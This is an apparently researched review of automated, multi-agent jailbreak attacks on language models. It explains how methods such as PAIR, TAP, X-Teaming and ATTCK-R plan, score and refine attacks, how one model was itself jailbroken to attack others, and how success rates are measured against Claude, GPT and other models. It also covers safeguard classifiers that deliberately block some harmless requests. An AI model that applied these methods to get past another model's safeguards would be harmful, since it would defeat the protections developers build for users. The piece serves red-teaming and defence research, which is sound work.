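# Multi-agent jailbreak attacks on deployed language models, and the defences tested against them

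## What is a jailbreak, and when is an attack multi-agent?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from software security, where it meant exploiting a flaw in a system to gain privileges the system withholds (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *JailbreakZoo*). People wrote the first jailbreaks for language models by hand. Since 2023 researchers have used other language models to write a prompt, read the answer and try again. More recently they have divided this work among several model-driven roles, so that one plans the attack, another writes the messages and another scores the replies. An automated attack is multi-agent when two or more such roles pass work to one another. Most published attacks of this kind come from red-teaming, which means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to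 find its weak points before somebody else does.

### What stands around a deployed model

A deployed model is a trained model that outsiders use by sending text and getting text back, through a chat window or a programming interface. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) gave his automated attackers only this access to three Anthropic models. They could not see the weights (the numbers learned in training) or any internal state. Security researchers call such a target a black box.

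The innermost protection is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI explains in its safety documentation for GPT-5 that models traditionally learned either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright. That approach works on openly malicious requests but is brittle when the prompt obscures what the user wants. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language mostly work by obscuring this. OpenAI responded by training for "safe-completions", which help as far as is safe and leave out the dangerous detail.

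Safeguard classifiers screen a model's prompts and answers. They are either separate models or detectors that read the target model's internal activity. Anthropic deliberately has the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests in order to catch the harmful ones. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it can be extensive. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August 2026 update made biology questions trigger a switch to a less capable model about 85% less often.

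OpenAI can also act against accounts. It can block an individual user's identifier from all further GPT-5 requests after suspicious biological or chemical activity, and an organisation that keeps breaking the rules can lose access altogether. These layers interact, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as potentially high risk. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so a jailbreak that used to work is unlikely to work now.

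Researchers often attack only part of a deployed system. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, such as filters added on top of it, and its experiments concentrate on the model level. The success rate in such an experiment measures how often attacks get past the model's refusal training, not whether the finished product would have let the answer through.

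### The terms of an attack

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the attacker's problem in one line. Given a target T, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is drawn from q_T(P).

Here q_T(P) is the target's distribution of answers to P. The judge is a model, a classifier or a person, and returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

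An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompt and answer, about half of them jailbreaks, then tested six candidate judges on the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the expert majority on 88% of the pairs, but wrongly flagged 16% of those that were not jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7%, but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount, so their published rates are probably too low.

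The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which the judge rules that the attack worked. For one harmful behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ to x_N, Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the target's answer and c is the judge. The trouble is in the "or". Chao and colleagues count requests: if any prompt in the whole search gets through, that request is a success. Franco counts attempts. One of his campaigns applied six fixed text transformations to each of 7,826 requests, which makes 46,956 attempts, and a request that fell to just one of the six added one success and five failures. Counted by request, the same campaign could score up to six times higher.

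Counting by request also makes the result depend on the query budget, the number of messages, retries and restarts the attacker may use against the target. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of thirty tries would succeed about 79% of the time. Real tries are not independent, but a success rate is still close to meaningless without its budget. Chao and colleagues allowed their own method at most 90 queries per request, while GCG, a rival method that uses the target's internals to search for effective strings of characters, used around 256,000.

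An attack is adaptive if it changes in response to the target's answers or to knowledge of the defence. It is single-turn if it arrives in one message and multi-turn if it spreads over a conversation. The attack by Chao and colleagues is both adaptive and single-turn, because the attacking model has a record of every earlier exchange but the target receives each new prompt with no history.

A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, not just one. Some writers use "universal" more loosely, for any template that can be filled with different requests, whether or not it works on most of them. Chao and colleagues tested ten popular human-written templates of this looser kind and found average success rates of 56% on Vicuna, a small open model, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2.

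None of these terms reflects how much damage a successful attack would do. An ASR, for example, counts a trivial success the same as a serious one. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, because no common standard existed. Its measures include how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broadly.

### HarmBench

Before 2024, nearly every research group used its own list of harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups in earlier work and concluded that the results were not comparable. The measured ASR could also change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens (the word fragments that models produce) the target was allowed to write.

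Their replacement, HarmBench, is the set that most later studies draw on, in whole or in part. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. They fall into seven subject areas:

- cybercrime
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright violation
- misinformation
- harassment
- illegal activities
- general harm

The behaviours also divide by form into 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 "contextual" requests that come with a supporting passage, and the 110 with images. The designers reserved 410 behaviours as a test set, on which nobody should tune an attack or a defence, and left 100 for development.

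One member of the HarmBench team took 20 random requests from each of several sets and spent ten minutes trying to answer each one with a search engine. Half of the sample from AdvBench, an older and still popular set, could be answered this way. None of the sampled contextual requests from HarmBench could, so an answer to one of them gives the user something a search would not. Models also complied with the contextual requests considerably more often.

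HarmBench's own judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the result is wrong. A malicious program that would not run still counts, because the designers wanted to test safety measures separately from competence. A high ASR on HarmBench therefore shows that the model often attempted harmful tasks, but not that anyone obtained working instructions.

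HarmBench was the first large comparison, covering 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a family of models, size made no difference to robustness. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised benchmark, but some studies use other sets of requests. Chao and colleagues took theirs from JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, and Franco assembled his own much larger set.

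### From test questions to named roles

The idea of using one language model to test another predates the jailbreak literature. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had DeepMind's Gopher model write half a million questions, put them to a chatbot built on the same model, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively 18,444 times, or 3.7% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but the questions became far less varied, and 78% of them contained the same word. These attacks were not quite jailbreaks, because a hand-written prompt, rather than refusal training, governed the chatbot's behaviour.

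In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a 2023 method from Chao and colleagues, an attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the prompt, answer and score and revises the prompt. Several of these loops run in parallel. On 100 requests, PAIR succeeded with 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average.

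Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the chain into a tree. Their method, TAP, repeats four steps:

1. The attacking model writes several variations of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluating model discards the unpromising ones before the target ever sees them.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers.
4. If none succeeded, only the best-scoring prompts survive to the next round.

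Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as roughly a single chain of this tree. On a subset of AdvBench requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Removing branching cut TAP's success against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. TAP uses the same two helpers as PAIR, so the whole improvement came from better search. When a later system with more roles reports a higher success rate, the added roles may therefore not be the reason.

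Both methods are still in use. Franco ran them against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP.

Systems with named roles followed in 2024. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built an early one, *GUARD*, to check whether models follow official guidelines. A "translator" turns a guideline into test questions, a "generator" wraps each question in a scenario, an "evaluator" measures how far the target's answer has moved from a refusal, and an "optimizer" suggests changes to the generator. By default, however, one model plays all four roles, and it is the same model as the target. The attack succeeded less often when the researchers used a different model for the roles.

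### How loose the label is

"Multi-agent", then, refers to the number of roles, not models, and there is no agreed minimum. Jin and colleagues' survey *JailbreakZoo*, whose lead author also built GUARD, lists both PAIR and GUARD as "multi-agent-based" jailbreaks. PAIR fits the definition given at the outset because its judge is a model whose verdict goes back to the attacker. However, one of the six judges that Chao and colleagues tested was a simple rule-based classifier. If that classifier replaced Llama Guard as the judge, the loop would be unchanged, but the attacking side would have only one model-driven role.

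Later work has the same ambiguity. *GuardVal* (2025) has a translator, generator, evaluator and optimizer too, but one attacking model plays the first three roles and the fourth is not a language-model role. *MT-JailBench* (2026) breaks multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts, such as a strategy, a way of writing and refining prompts, a judge and a rule for when to restart. ActorBreaker has the same parts as X-Teaming, but only the X-Teaming paper presents its method as a team of agents.

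| Attack | Roles on the attacking side | Models playing them | Does the score reach the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | question-writer, classifier | two, one a smaller relative of the other | only in the variants that learn from it |
| PAIR, 2023 | attacker, judge | two | yes |
| TAP, 2023 | attacker, evaluator | two | yes, and it also prunes |
| GUARD, 2024 | translator, generator, evaluator, optimizer | one by default, the same as the target | yes, through the optimizer |

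X-Teaming, the 2025 system of Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, has four roles and runs them on two models.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that a single agent playing every role did about as well as a team of agents on ordinary tasks in coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, and cost less. The paper defines an agent as a base model plus instructions and tools, and observes that most multi-agent systems use the same base model throughout. In those systems, one model can take the roles in turn within a single conversation. Its transcripts have the same distribution as those of the separate agents if the tools behave predictably, the choice of who acts next depends only on what is visible in the conversation, and the randomness is the same.

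That study did not test attacks, and its proof assumes that every role works from one shared history. A jailbreak system might gain something by hiding the attacker's plans from its judge, or by combining models that fail in different ways. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on claims that cooperation helps. If one model with four sets of instructions outperforms one model with two, researchers should rule out the extra instructions and extra queries as explanations before crediting cooperation.

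### Two neighbours with similar names

Prompt injection is the attack most often confused with jailbreaking. In its indirect form, the hostile text is in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a résumé with instructions in white type, and the user may have no part in the attack. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate how an attack is delivered from what the attacker wants to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, which excludes text that only diverts an assistant from one permitted task to another.

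The other related kind of attack targets a system made of several models that plan, remember, use tools and write to one another. A hostile message that corrupts one of them may spread to the rest. Mia and colleagues found that such a system can give a safe final answer even when its planning or memory is already compromised. In the multi-agent attacks that descend from PAIR and TAP, the attacker uses several agents, and the target may be a single chatbot. Mia and colleagues therefore class PAIR and TAP as attacks on the channel between user and agent, and reserve "agent–agent" for attacks on the messages that agents send each other.

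## How do cooperating agents search for a jailbreak?

X-Teaming, which Rahman and colleagues released in April 2025, is the clearest published example of an attack by a team of agents. It attacks over several turns, and the target processes each new message along with the whole conversation so far, including any concessions in its earlier replies. PAIR, by contrast, sent each prompt in a new conversation. X-Teaming can therefore make progress in small steps, and most of the system is devoted to checking whether a step helped.

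### Four roles and one score

The system starts from a single harmful request. A planner writes a batch of plans for getting it answered. Each plan outlines a whole conversation, from a neutral opening to the request itself. The planner has access to its earlier plans when it writes the next batch, which pushes it towards new ones. The other three roles carry out the plans.

| Role | What it receives | What it hands on |
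|---|---|---|
| Planner | the request and its own earlier plans; later, the conversation and its scores | a plan, or extra steps for a plan that ran out |
| Attacker | one plan, the conversation so far and the scores | the next message to the target |
| Verifier | the target's reply | a score from 1 to 5 |
| Prompt optimiser | a message that made the score fall | a rewritten message |

The verifier scores every reply as it arrives. A 1 means a complete refusal or an irrelevant answer, and a 5 means full compliance with the harmful request. If v_t is the score at turn t, the system chooses its next move like this:

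- If v_t = 5, the attack has succeeded and stops.
- If v_t ≥ v_{t−1}, the attacker goes on to the next step of the plan.
- If v_t < v_{t−1}, the prompt optimiser rewrites the message, up to a fixed number of times, in search of a version that scores higher.
- If the plan runs out before a 5 and some turns remain, the planner adds steps to it.
- If the turns run out too, the system drops the conversation and starts another plan.

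The optimiser uses TextGrad, a method modelled on how neural networks learn. In ordinary training, a gradient shows which way to adjust each number in the network to reduce an error. TextGrad replaces the gradient with a model's written explanation of why a piece of text fell short, and this explanation guides the rewrite.

The whole loop is a form of hill climbing with restarts. The system extends the conversation one message at a time, keeping each message that doesn't lower the verifier's score and trying to repair each one that does. When it gets stuck, it starts again from a different point. TAP, described above, explored several branches at once and pruned the weak ones, whereas X-Teaming follows a single line in each conversation and gets its breadth from the number of plans.

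The loop depends on a graded score. If the judge returned only 0 or 1, all failures would score the same, and the attacker couldn't tell which attempts came closer to succeeding. Grading assumes that a partly helpful reply is a step towards a fully harmful one. This is often true when a conversation escalates gradually, but a model can also give plenty of general information and then refuse to provide the harmful details. The scores then rise for several turns, but the attack still fails.

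### Results on the models of 2025

Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming on a HarmBench subset that *MT-JailBench* puts at 159 requests. They counted a request as a success if any reply in any of its conversations scored 5. The strongest earlier method in their comparison was ActorAttack, a 2024 multi-turn attack that its developers later renamed ActorBreaker.

| Target | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
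|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 67.9% (larger budget) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not reported | 96.2% (larger budget) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.1% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.6% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3-8B with extra multi-turn safety training | 21.4% | 91.8% |

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the commercial ones several times. For comparison, the same paper reports a success rate for PAIR of 39% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

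X-Teaming's improvement over the older method varies widely between target models. It gained about 30 percentage points on DeepSeek V3 and about 45 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did very slightly worse on Llama-3-70B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it gained 1.4 points, and needed a larger budget to do it. The ordinary budget allowed 10 plans of up to 7 turns each, or 70 turns per request before counting rewrites. The larger budget allowed 50 plans of up to 10 turns, or 500.

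The two methods were probably not tested on the same list of requests for some targets. No whole number of successes out of 159 requests gives some of ActorAttack's scores (84.5%, 66.5% and 79.0%), but all three are possible with 200, the number of plain requests in the full HarmBench set. This mismatch hardly matters for a gap of 45 points, but it makes a gap of 1.4 points impossible to interpret.

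The largest gap in the table, 70 points, is for the last model, which had received extra training on SafeMTData, a set of safety conversations that came out of the ActorAttack project. Rahman and colleagues suspect that this training fits one attack too closely. The gap is good evidence that the training failed to carry over to a new attack, but it exaggerates how much better X-Teaming is at attacking in general, because the model had been prepared only for ActorAttack.

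Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newer of the two Anthropic models and had a reputation for robustness, but with the same large budget, the attacks succeeded on 96.2% of requests, compared with just over two-thirds for its predecessor. The paper offers no tested explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did take more effort to jailbreak than any other target, while DeepSeek V3 took the fewest plans.

Successful attacks took about four turns on average and roughly 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the target. The smallest context window among the targets (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) was 8,000 tokens, so the attacks did not work by filling the window until the target's instructions dropped out of it.

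Success also depended on the subject of the request. Cybercrime requests succeeded every time on all but one of the targets. Requests in HarmBench's misinformation and general-harm categories succeeded less often, at 48.1% and 41.2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An average success rate over HarmBench therefore depends partly on how many requests of each kind it contains.

The scoring is also circular, because the same verifier is used to steer the search and judge its success. The system therefore looks for replies that this verifier rates highly. The verifier was GPT-4o, which was also one of the targets. Rahman and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of HarmBench's own classifier and found 84.5% agreement on average, against 69% for Llama Guard 3. That agreement is respectable, but the true success rates could still differ from the published ones by more than some of the gaps in the table.

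### What more plans, turns and rewrites bought

Rahman and colleagues also varied one part of the budget at a time. They ran these tests only on the Llama-3-8B model with extra safety training, and used HarmBench's development requests rather than its test set. The reported percentages all fit a list of 41 requests, the number left after removing the 159 test requests from the 200 plain ones. Each request would then change a percentage by about 2.4 points.

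With the optimiser switched off and conversations limited to seven turns, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of the requests with 10 plans and 97.6% with 40. Using 50 plans did not raise the rate, but only one of the 41 requests was left to break.

The length of the conversation made an even bigger difference. With 10 plans and no optimiser, the attack succeeded on 19.5% of requests in two turns, 92.7% in eight and 87.8% in ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that long conversations dilute the context for both attacker and target, but a drop of two requests is too small to show that. In the plan experiment, the same set-up succeeded on 70.7% of requests with seven turns. An eighth turn alone would therefore have broken nine more requests, though some of that jump is probably due to chance.

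Rewriting had a similarly steep effect. The success rate rose from 70.7% with no rewrites to 92.7% with one and 97.6% with two, then fell to 90.2% with three or four. That drop amounts to about three requests and is most likely noise again, since a system allowed four rewrites can always stop after two.

These results show that the parts of the system can substitute for one another. Forty plans without an optimiser did exactly as well as 10 plans with two rewrites. Both routes give the attacker more attempts, and none of the three experiments held the number of messages constant while removing a role. They therefore show that a bigger budget helps the search, but not that dividing the work among four roles makes it effective. When *MT-JailBench* held every method to the same limited budget, X-Teaming did worse on all four targets.

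A short calculation shows how far repetition alone might go. Suppose that each plan had the same independent chance p of breaking a request. A success rate of 70.7% with 10 plans means that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.707,

which makes p about 11.5%. Forty such plans would then succeed

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰ ≈ 99.3%

of the time. The measured rate was 97.6%, one request short of perfect. So the gain from 10 plans to 40 is roughly what one would expect from drawing more tickets in the same lottery. The calculation leans heavily on the word "independent", though, and real requests also differ in difficulty.

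### Why varied plans matter

The main argument for having a planner is that varied plans are less likely to all fail together. If the agents tried forty copies of one plan and the target refused the first for a reason that applied to all of them, the other thirty-nine would be wasted.

Rahman and colleagues measured variety with a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The diversity score is higher when the lists for two plans differ more. X-Teaming's plans averaged 0.702 and ActorAttack's 0.278. For the messages the attackers sent, the averages were 0.466 and 0.288. X-Teaming therefore loses most of its advantage in variety when its plans are turned into conversations, perhaps because all the conversations about one request have to aim for the same result.

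The score measures how different the plans are, not how well they work. On Llama-3-70B, far more varied plans brought no gain. *MT-JailBench* tests the value of varied plans more directly by comparing X-Teaming's pool of plans with repeated runs of Crescendo, an older attack that uses one fixed strategy in every conversation. The refinement and retry rules were the same for both, and Crescendo's runs varied only because language models choose words with some randomness. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly as it worked through its plans, and the two ended with similar success rates. An attacker who only wants an answer may therefore gain little from an elaborate planner.

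A red team needs varied attacks because it wants to find all the ways to jailbreak a model. Perez and colleagues rewarded a question-writing model when its questions drew offensive replies, but the questions became very similar. Such a system has a high success rate but shows the developer only one weakness. Variety also makes the conversations more useful for training, and Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to generate XGuard-Train, a safety training set of 30,000 conversations.

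### Attackers that keep notes

X-Teaming's planner learns from failed conversations while working on a request, but starts over with the next one. Several systems from 2026 retain what they learn across requests.

*Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called EMJO. Three agents, an attacker, an analyser and a judge, repeatedly probe the target, evaluate its reply and revise the attempt. An "experience bank" stores successful prompts and reusable patterns from earlier rounds and earlier tasks. On two sets of requests, EMJO beat existing black-box methods by up to 11 percentage points and cut the average number of queries by a factor of up to 7.9. Both figures are the best results across several models, so the typical gain was smaller.

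*ASTRA* (2026) does something similar, but also keeps failed strategies. After every interaction, it extracts a strategy and labels it effective, promising or ineffective. Recording the ineffective ones is meant to save queries, since the attacker can avoid trying them again.

Neither result isolates what the memory contributes, but *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. This is a different Rahman from the one behind X-Teaming. The attacker has separate modules to plan the conversation, keep a running summary of its progress, extract reusable tactics after each run, and choose where to resume when a run fails. Instead of restarting, as X-Teaming does, the last module returns to an earlier point at which the target was still cooperating and continues with a revised plan.

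The *ATTCK-R* experiments also used somewhat better-protected targets. Each model was given a safety prompt before the conversation, listing what to decline. This prompt alone cut the average success rate of GALA, an earlier multi-turn attack, from 89.6% to 60.8%. The requests came from JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and an attack succeeded if a judge found a severe violation within eight turns and three retries.

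Against these protected models, ATTCK-R had an average success rate of 70.6%. Its planning module alone reached 63.8%. Of the two other additions, the store of tactics accounted for most of the further gain, while resuming from an earlier point mainly made the attack faster. On GPT-5.5, the only commercial target, ATTCK-R reached 61% on JailbreakBench and 60% on HarmBench, compared with 55% and 58% for GALA. This advantage was modest, and it was smaller on HarmBench, the larger set of requests.

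*ATTCK-R* adapted X-Teaming and reran it under the same protection, where it averaged 67.2%. X-Teaming trailed ATTCK-R by zero to four points on each model, and the paper estimates its judge's error at about 2.5 points either way. A system with memory and a system without it therefore performed about equally well. ATTCK-R's small lead also took many more tokens, about 53,000 per conversation compared with roughly 32,000 for X-Teaming.

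Rahman, Rohde and colleagues found that the store of tactics nearly stopped growing after repeated runs. If that holds more widely, there may be few enough distinct approaches that matter for a defender to catalogue them, although the researchers did not test whether a catalogue would improve a defence. Most of the models they tried as attackers refused to write hostile prompts, even for declared red-teaming. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16 to 21 of 100 requests, and only one family of open models cooperated throughout. Refusal training therefore hinders an attack in the attacking model as well as in the target, at least until someone removes it from the attacker.

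Memory also makes success rates harder to interpret. When a system carries lessons from one request to the next, its result on the hundredth request depends on the previous ninety-nine, and the order of the requests can affect the outcome. The query count should also include the queries that filled the memory. An average of a few queries per request may be accurate for an attacker with hundreds of requests but badly misleading for one with a single request and an empty memory. As the stored lessons become more general, the system also gets closer to finding a universal jailbreak, which is more serious than the same number of separate successes.

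### Learning from reward

Besides keeping written notes, an attack system can learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for good outcomes and gradually favours the actions that earned it. *MazeBreaker* takes this approach. Its name comes from an analogy with a rat that doesn't know where a maze's exit is and has to learn from each turn it takes. Its developers compared it with six other methods on 13 models and found it especially effective on four commercial ones: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Air, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

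*PathSeeker* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe an earlier version, with the same maze, the same four commercial targets and the same number of models. It builds each prompt from the harmful question and a template that surrounds it. One agent chooses how to alter the question and the other how to alter the template, each from five kinds of change. A language model then rewrites the text.

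In PathSeeker, the two agents that make the choices are small neural networks that cannot write sentences. The system is "multi-agent" in the older sense from reinforcement learning, meaning that several learners share an environment. It also fits the newer sense, because it uses language models alongside those networks to rewrite the prompts and judge the replies.

To reward their agents, earlier attacks based on reinforcement learning needed a sample harmful answer to compare with the target's reply. Lin and colleagues had noticed during manual jailbreak attempts that a model's replies became fuller and richer in vocabulary before it complied. They therefore reward the agents when a reply contains more relevant content than the previous one, or when the judge considers it more harmful. Like X-Teaming's five-point scale, this method rewards partial progress, because full success is too rare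 to learn from.

PathSeeker directly compares one agent with two. The best single template found through random changes with no learning got Llama-2-7B to answer 74 of 100 harmful questions, compared with 78 for one agent and 98 for two. Because each figure is for a single template, it measures something close to a universal jailbreak. Lin and colleagues credit the multi-agent design for the improvement.

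The experiment alone cannot support that conclusion. The single agent used a different learning algorithm from the pair and had to choose among all 25 combinations of changes at once, and either difference might explain the result. The advantage also shrinks when the attacker may try the five best templates on each question instead of one, with rates of 91%, 94% and 98%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, random changes already reached 97% with one template, which left almost no room for learning to help.

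The choice of judge had a larger effect than the number of agents. Under GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the reward during the search, PathSeeker's best template had a success rate of 82% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under Llama Guard 3, which was not used in the search, the rate was 45%, still well above the 31% reached by the best rival method. PathSeeker started from 77 human-written templates that earlier researchers had selected because they worked, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its success depends heavily on them.

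### Splitting the request

In all these systems, the agents work together to persuade the target. *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) instead divided the request itself among three agents, so that no single exchange revealed its purpose. It reported success on 77.5% to 95.4% of 520 AdvBench requests, depending on the target model. However, the six targets were small or old, and the judge counted almost any relevant reply as a success. The study also did not test reasoning models, which might recognise the purpose when the pieces are recombined.

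## How often have automated attackers succeeded, and against which models?

Published success rates for automated jailbreaks range from zero to 100%. Researchers reported both extremes in 2026 for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so progress between model generations explains little of the spread. Most of it comes from what the researchers counted and how freely the attacker could vary its approach.

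### 2025: commercial models as attackers

The strongest commercial models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so early attack systems relied on weaker open models or on models without refusal training. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) instead jailbroke the attacking model first. A human red-teamer persuaded one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help, and the same conversation then worked on all but two of the other models they tried.

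The converted model plans an attack and holds a conversation with the target, and GPT-4o then judges the result and gives its reasons. If the attack fails, the converted model tries again with its failed attempts still in context. It makes up to ten attempts with its own strategies, then up to ten with each of eight strategies that human experts wrote, so one request can take up to 90 conversations. PAIR uses the same loop with single prompts instead of whole conversations. Both methods are multi-agent only in a limited sense, because one model does all the planning and writing.

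Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of HarmBench's 200 plain requests, about the same rate as expert humans. The most successful attacking model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on only 60.5% of requests, and at least one older method did better. Human-written strategies helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so o3's result is partly due to people. X-Teaming, which uses four roles, reached 94.3% and 67.9% respectively on models with the same names, but with a different judge and fewer requests.

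Kritz and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of its conversations produced a harmful answer. GPT-4o made the first selection, and o3 then checked it using instructions that no attacker saw. The second check guarded against circular scoring like that in X-Teaming. Attackers that scored themselves in trial runs reported many false successes. The check is less reassuring for the 60.5% figure, because o3 was both the attacker and the final judge.

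Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, also used no judge during the attack. Each attacker was a single reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in a private scratchpad before it answers. The attacker received one set of written instructions and then talked to the target for ten turns, with no scores, restarts or helpers.

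The researchers tested four automated attackers against nine target models on 70 requests. Three judge models rated the answers from 0 to 5, and only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. The headline rate of 97.14% means that at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded on 68 of the 70 requests, so it is not the success rate against any particular model.

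Success rates varied widely between targets. At least one of the four attackers obtained an answer with the top score of 5 on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 61.4% to GPT-4o, 34.3% to o4-mini and 2.9% (two requests) to Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations made the difference, since no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of the same requests when the researchers asked directly.

The attackers' success rates varied nearly as much. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to comply. Qwen3 235B managed this for 12.9%, largely because it kept revealing its plan to the target. Kritz and colleagues had given up on DeepSeek-R1 as an attacker because it took the harmful request as an instruction to itself and refused. They suspected that it needed different instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues evidently found ones that worked. A low success rate may therefore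 result from poor instructions to the attacker rather than from a safe target.

### Searching and persuading: three Claude models in 2026

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a far larger test in 2026. The first report, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, appeared in June. Franco's revision, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, added Fable 5.1 and a new panel of judges. The attackers worked through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

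They used four methods. TAP and PAIR, described above, each pair an attacking model with a scoring model. In PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), one model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive and gets no feedback. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises, such as encodings and templates, without using an agent.

A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attack, and five models from different companies then re-examined every flagged answer: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. Gemini accepted only 20% of the flagged answers, while the other judges each accepted between 58% and 67%, so most flagged answers could count only if all four of the others accepted them.

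This panel was stricter than the first version's, which decided by majority vote among three judges. One of those three accepted 99–100% of cases, so an attack almost always needed only one more vote to count as a success. The strongest attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 11% of the time under the old panel and 8.52% under the new one. Franco also found that roughly a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge that read only the opening lines would misclassify them.

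To compare the three models, Franco pooled TAP and PAP, the two methods that ran against all of them on every request. The pooled rates are 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Each request enters the denominator twice, once for each method, so a pooled rate is simply an average. For Opus 4.8,

(8.52% + 3.00%) / 2 = 5.76%.

A real attacker could run both methods on the same request and would need only one to work. The share of requests on which at least one method succeeded must lie between the higher of the two rates and their sum. That gives 8.5–11.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.0–5.4% for Fable 5 and 8.8–16.4% for Fable 5.1. The pooled rates therefore understate how many requests an attacker could get answered, and for Fable 5.1 the true share may be twice the pooled one.

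TAP succeeded far more often than fixed disguises. Fixed disguises worked in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). TAP's success rates were 8.52% on Opus 4.8, 5.02% on Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1.

Franco attributes this gap to adaptation, meaning that the attacker rewrites its prompt after a refusal, but adaptation can explain only part of it. Slightly more than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round, before the attacker had seen any answer from the target. Much of the advantage over fixed disguises probably comes from having a model write several new prompts for each request.

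PAP also writes a new prompt, but only one, which rewrites the request persuasively. It succeeded on 3.00% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, it succeeded almost as often as a full tree search.

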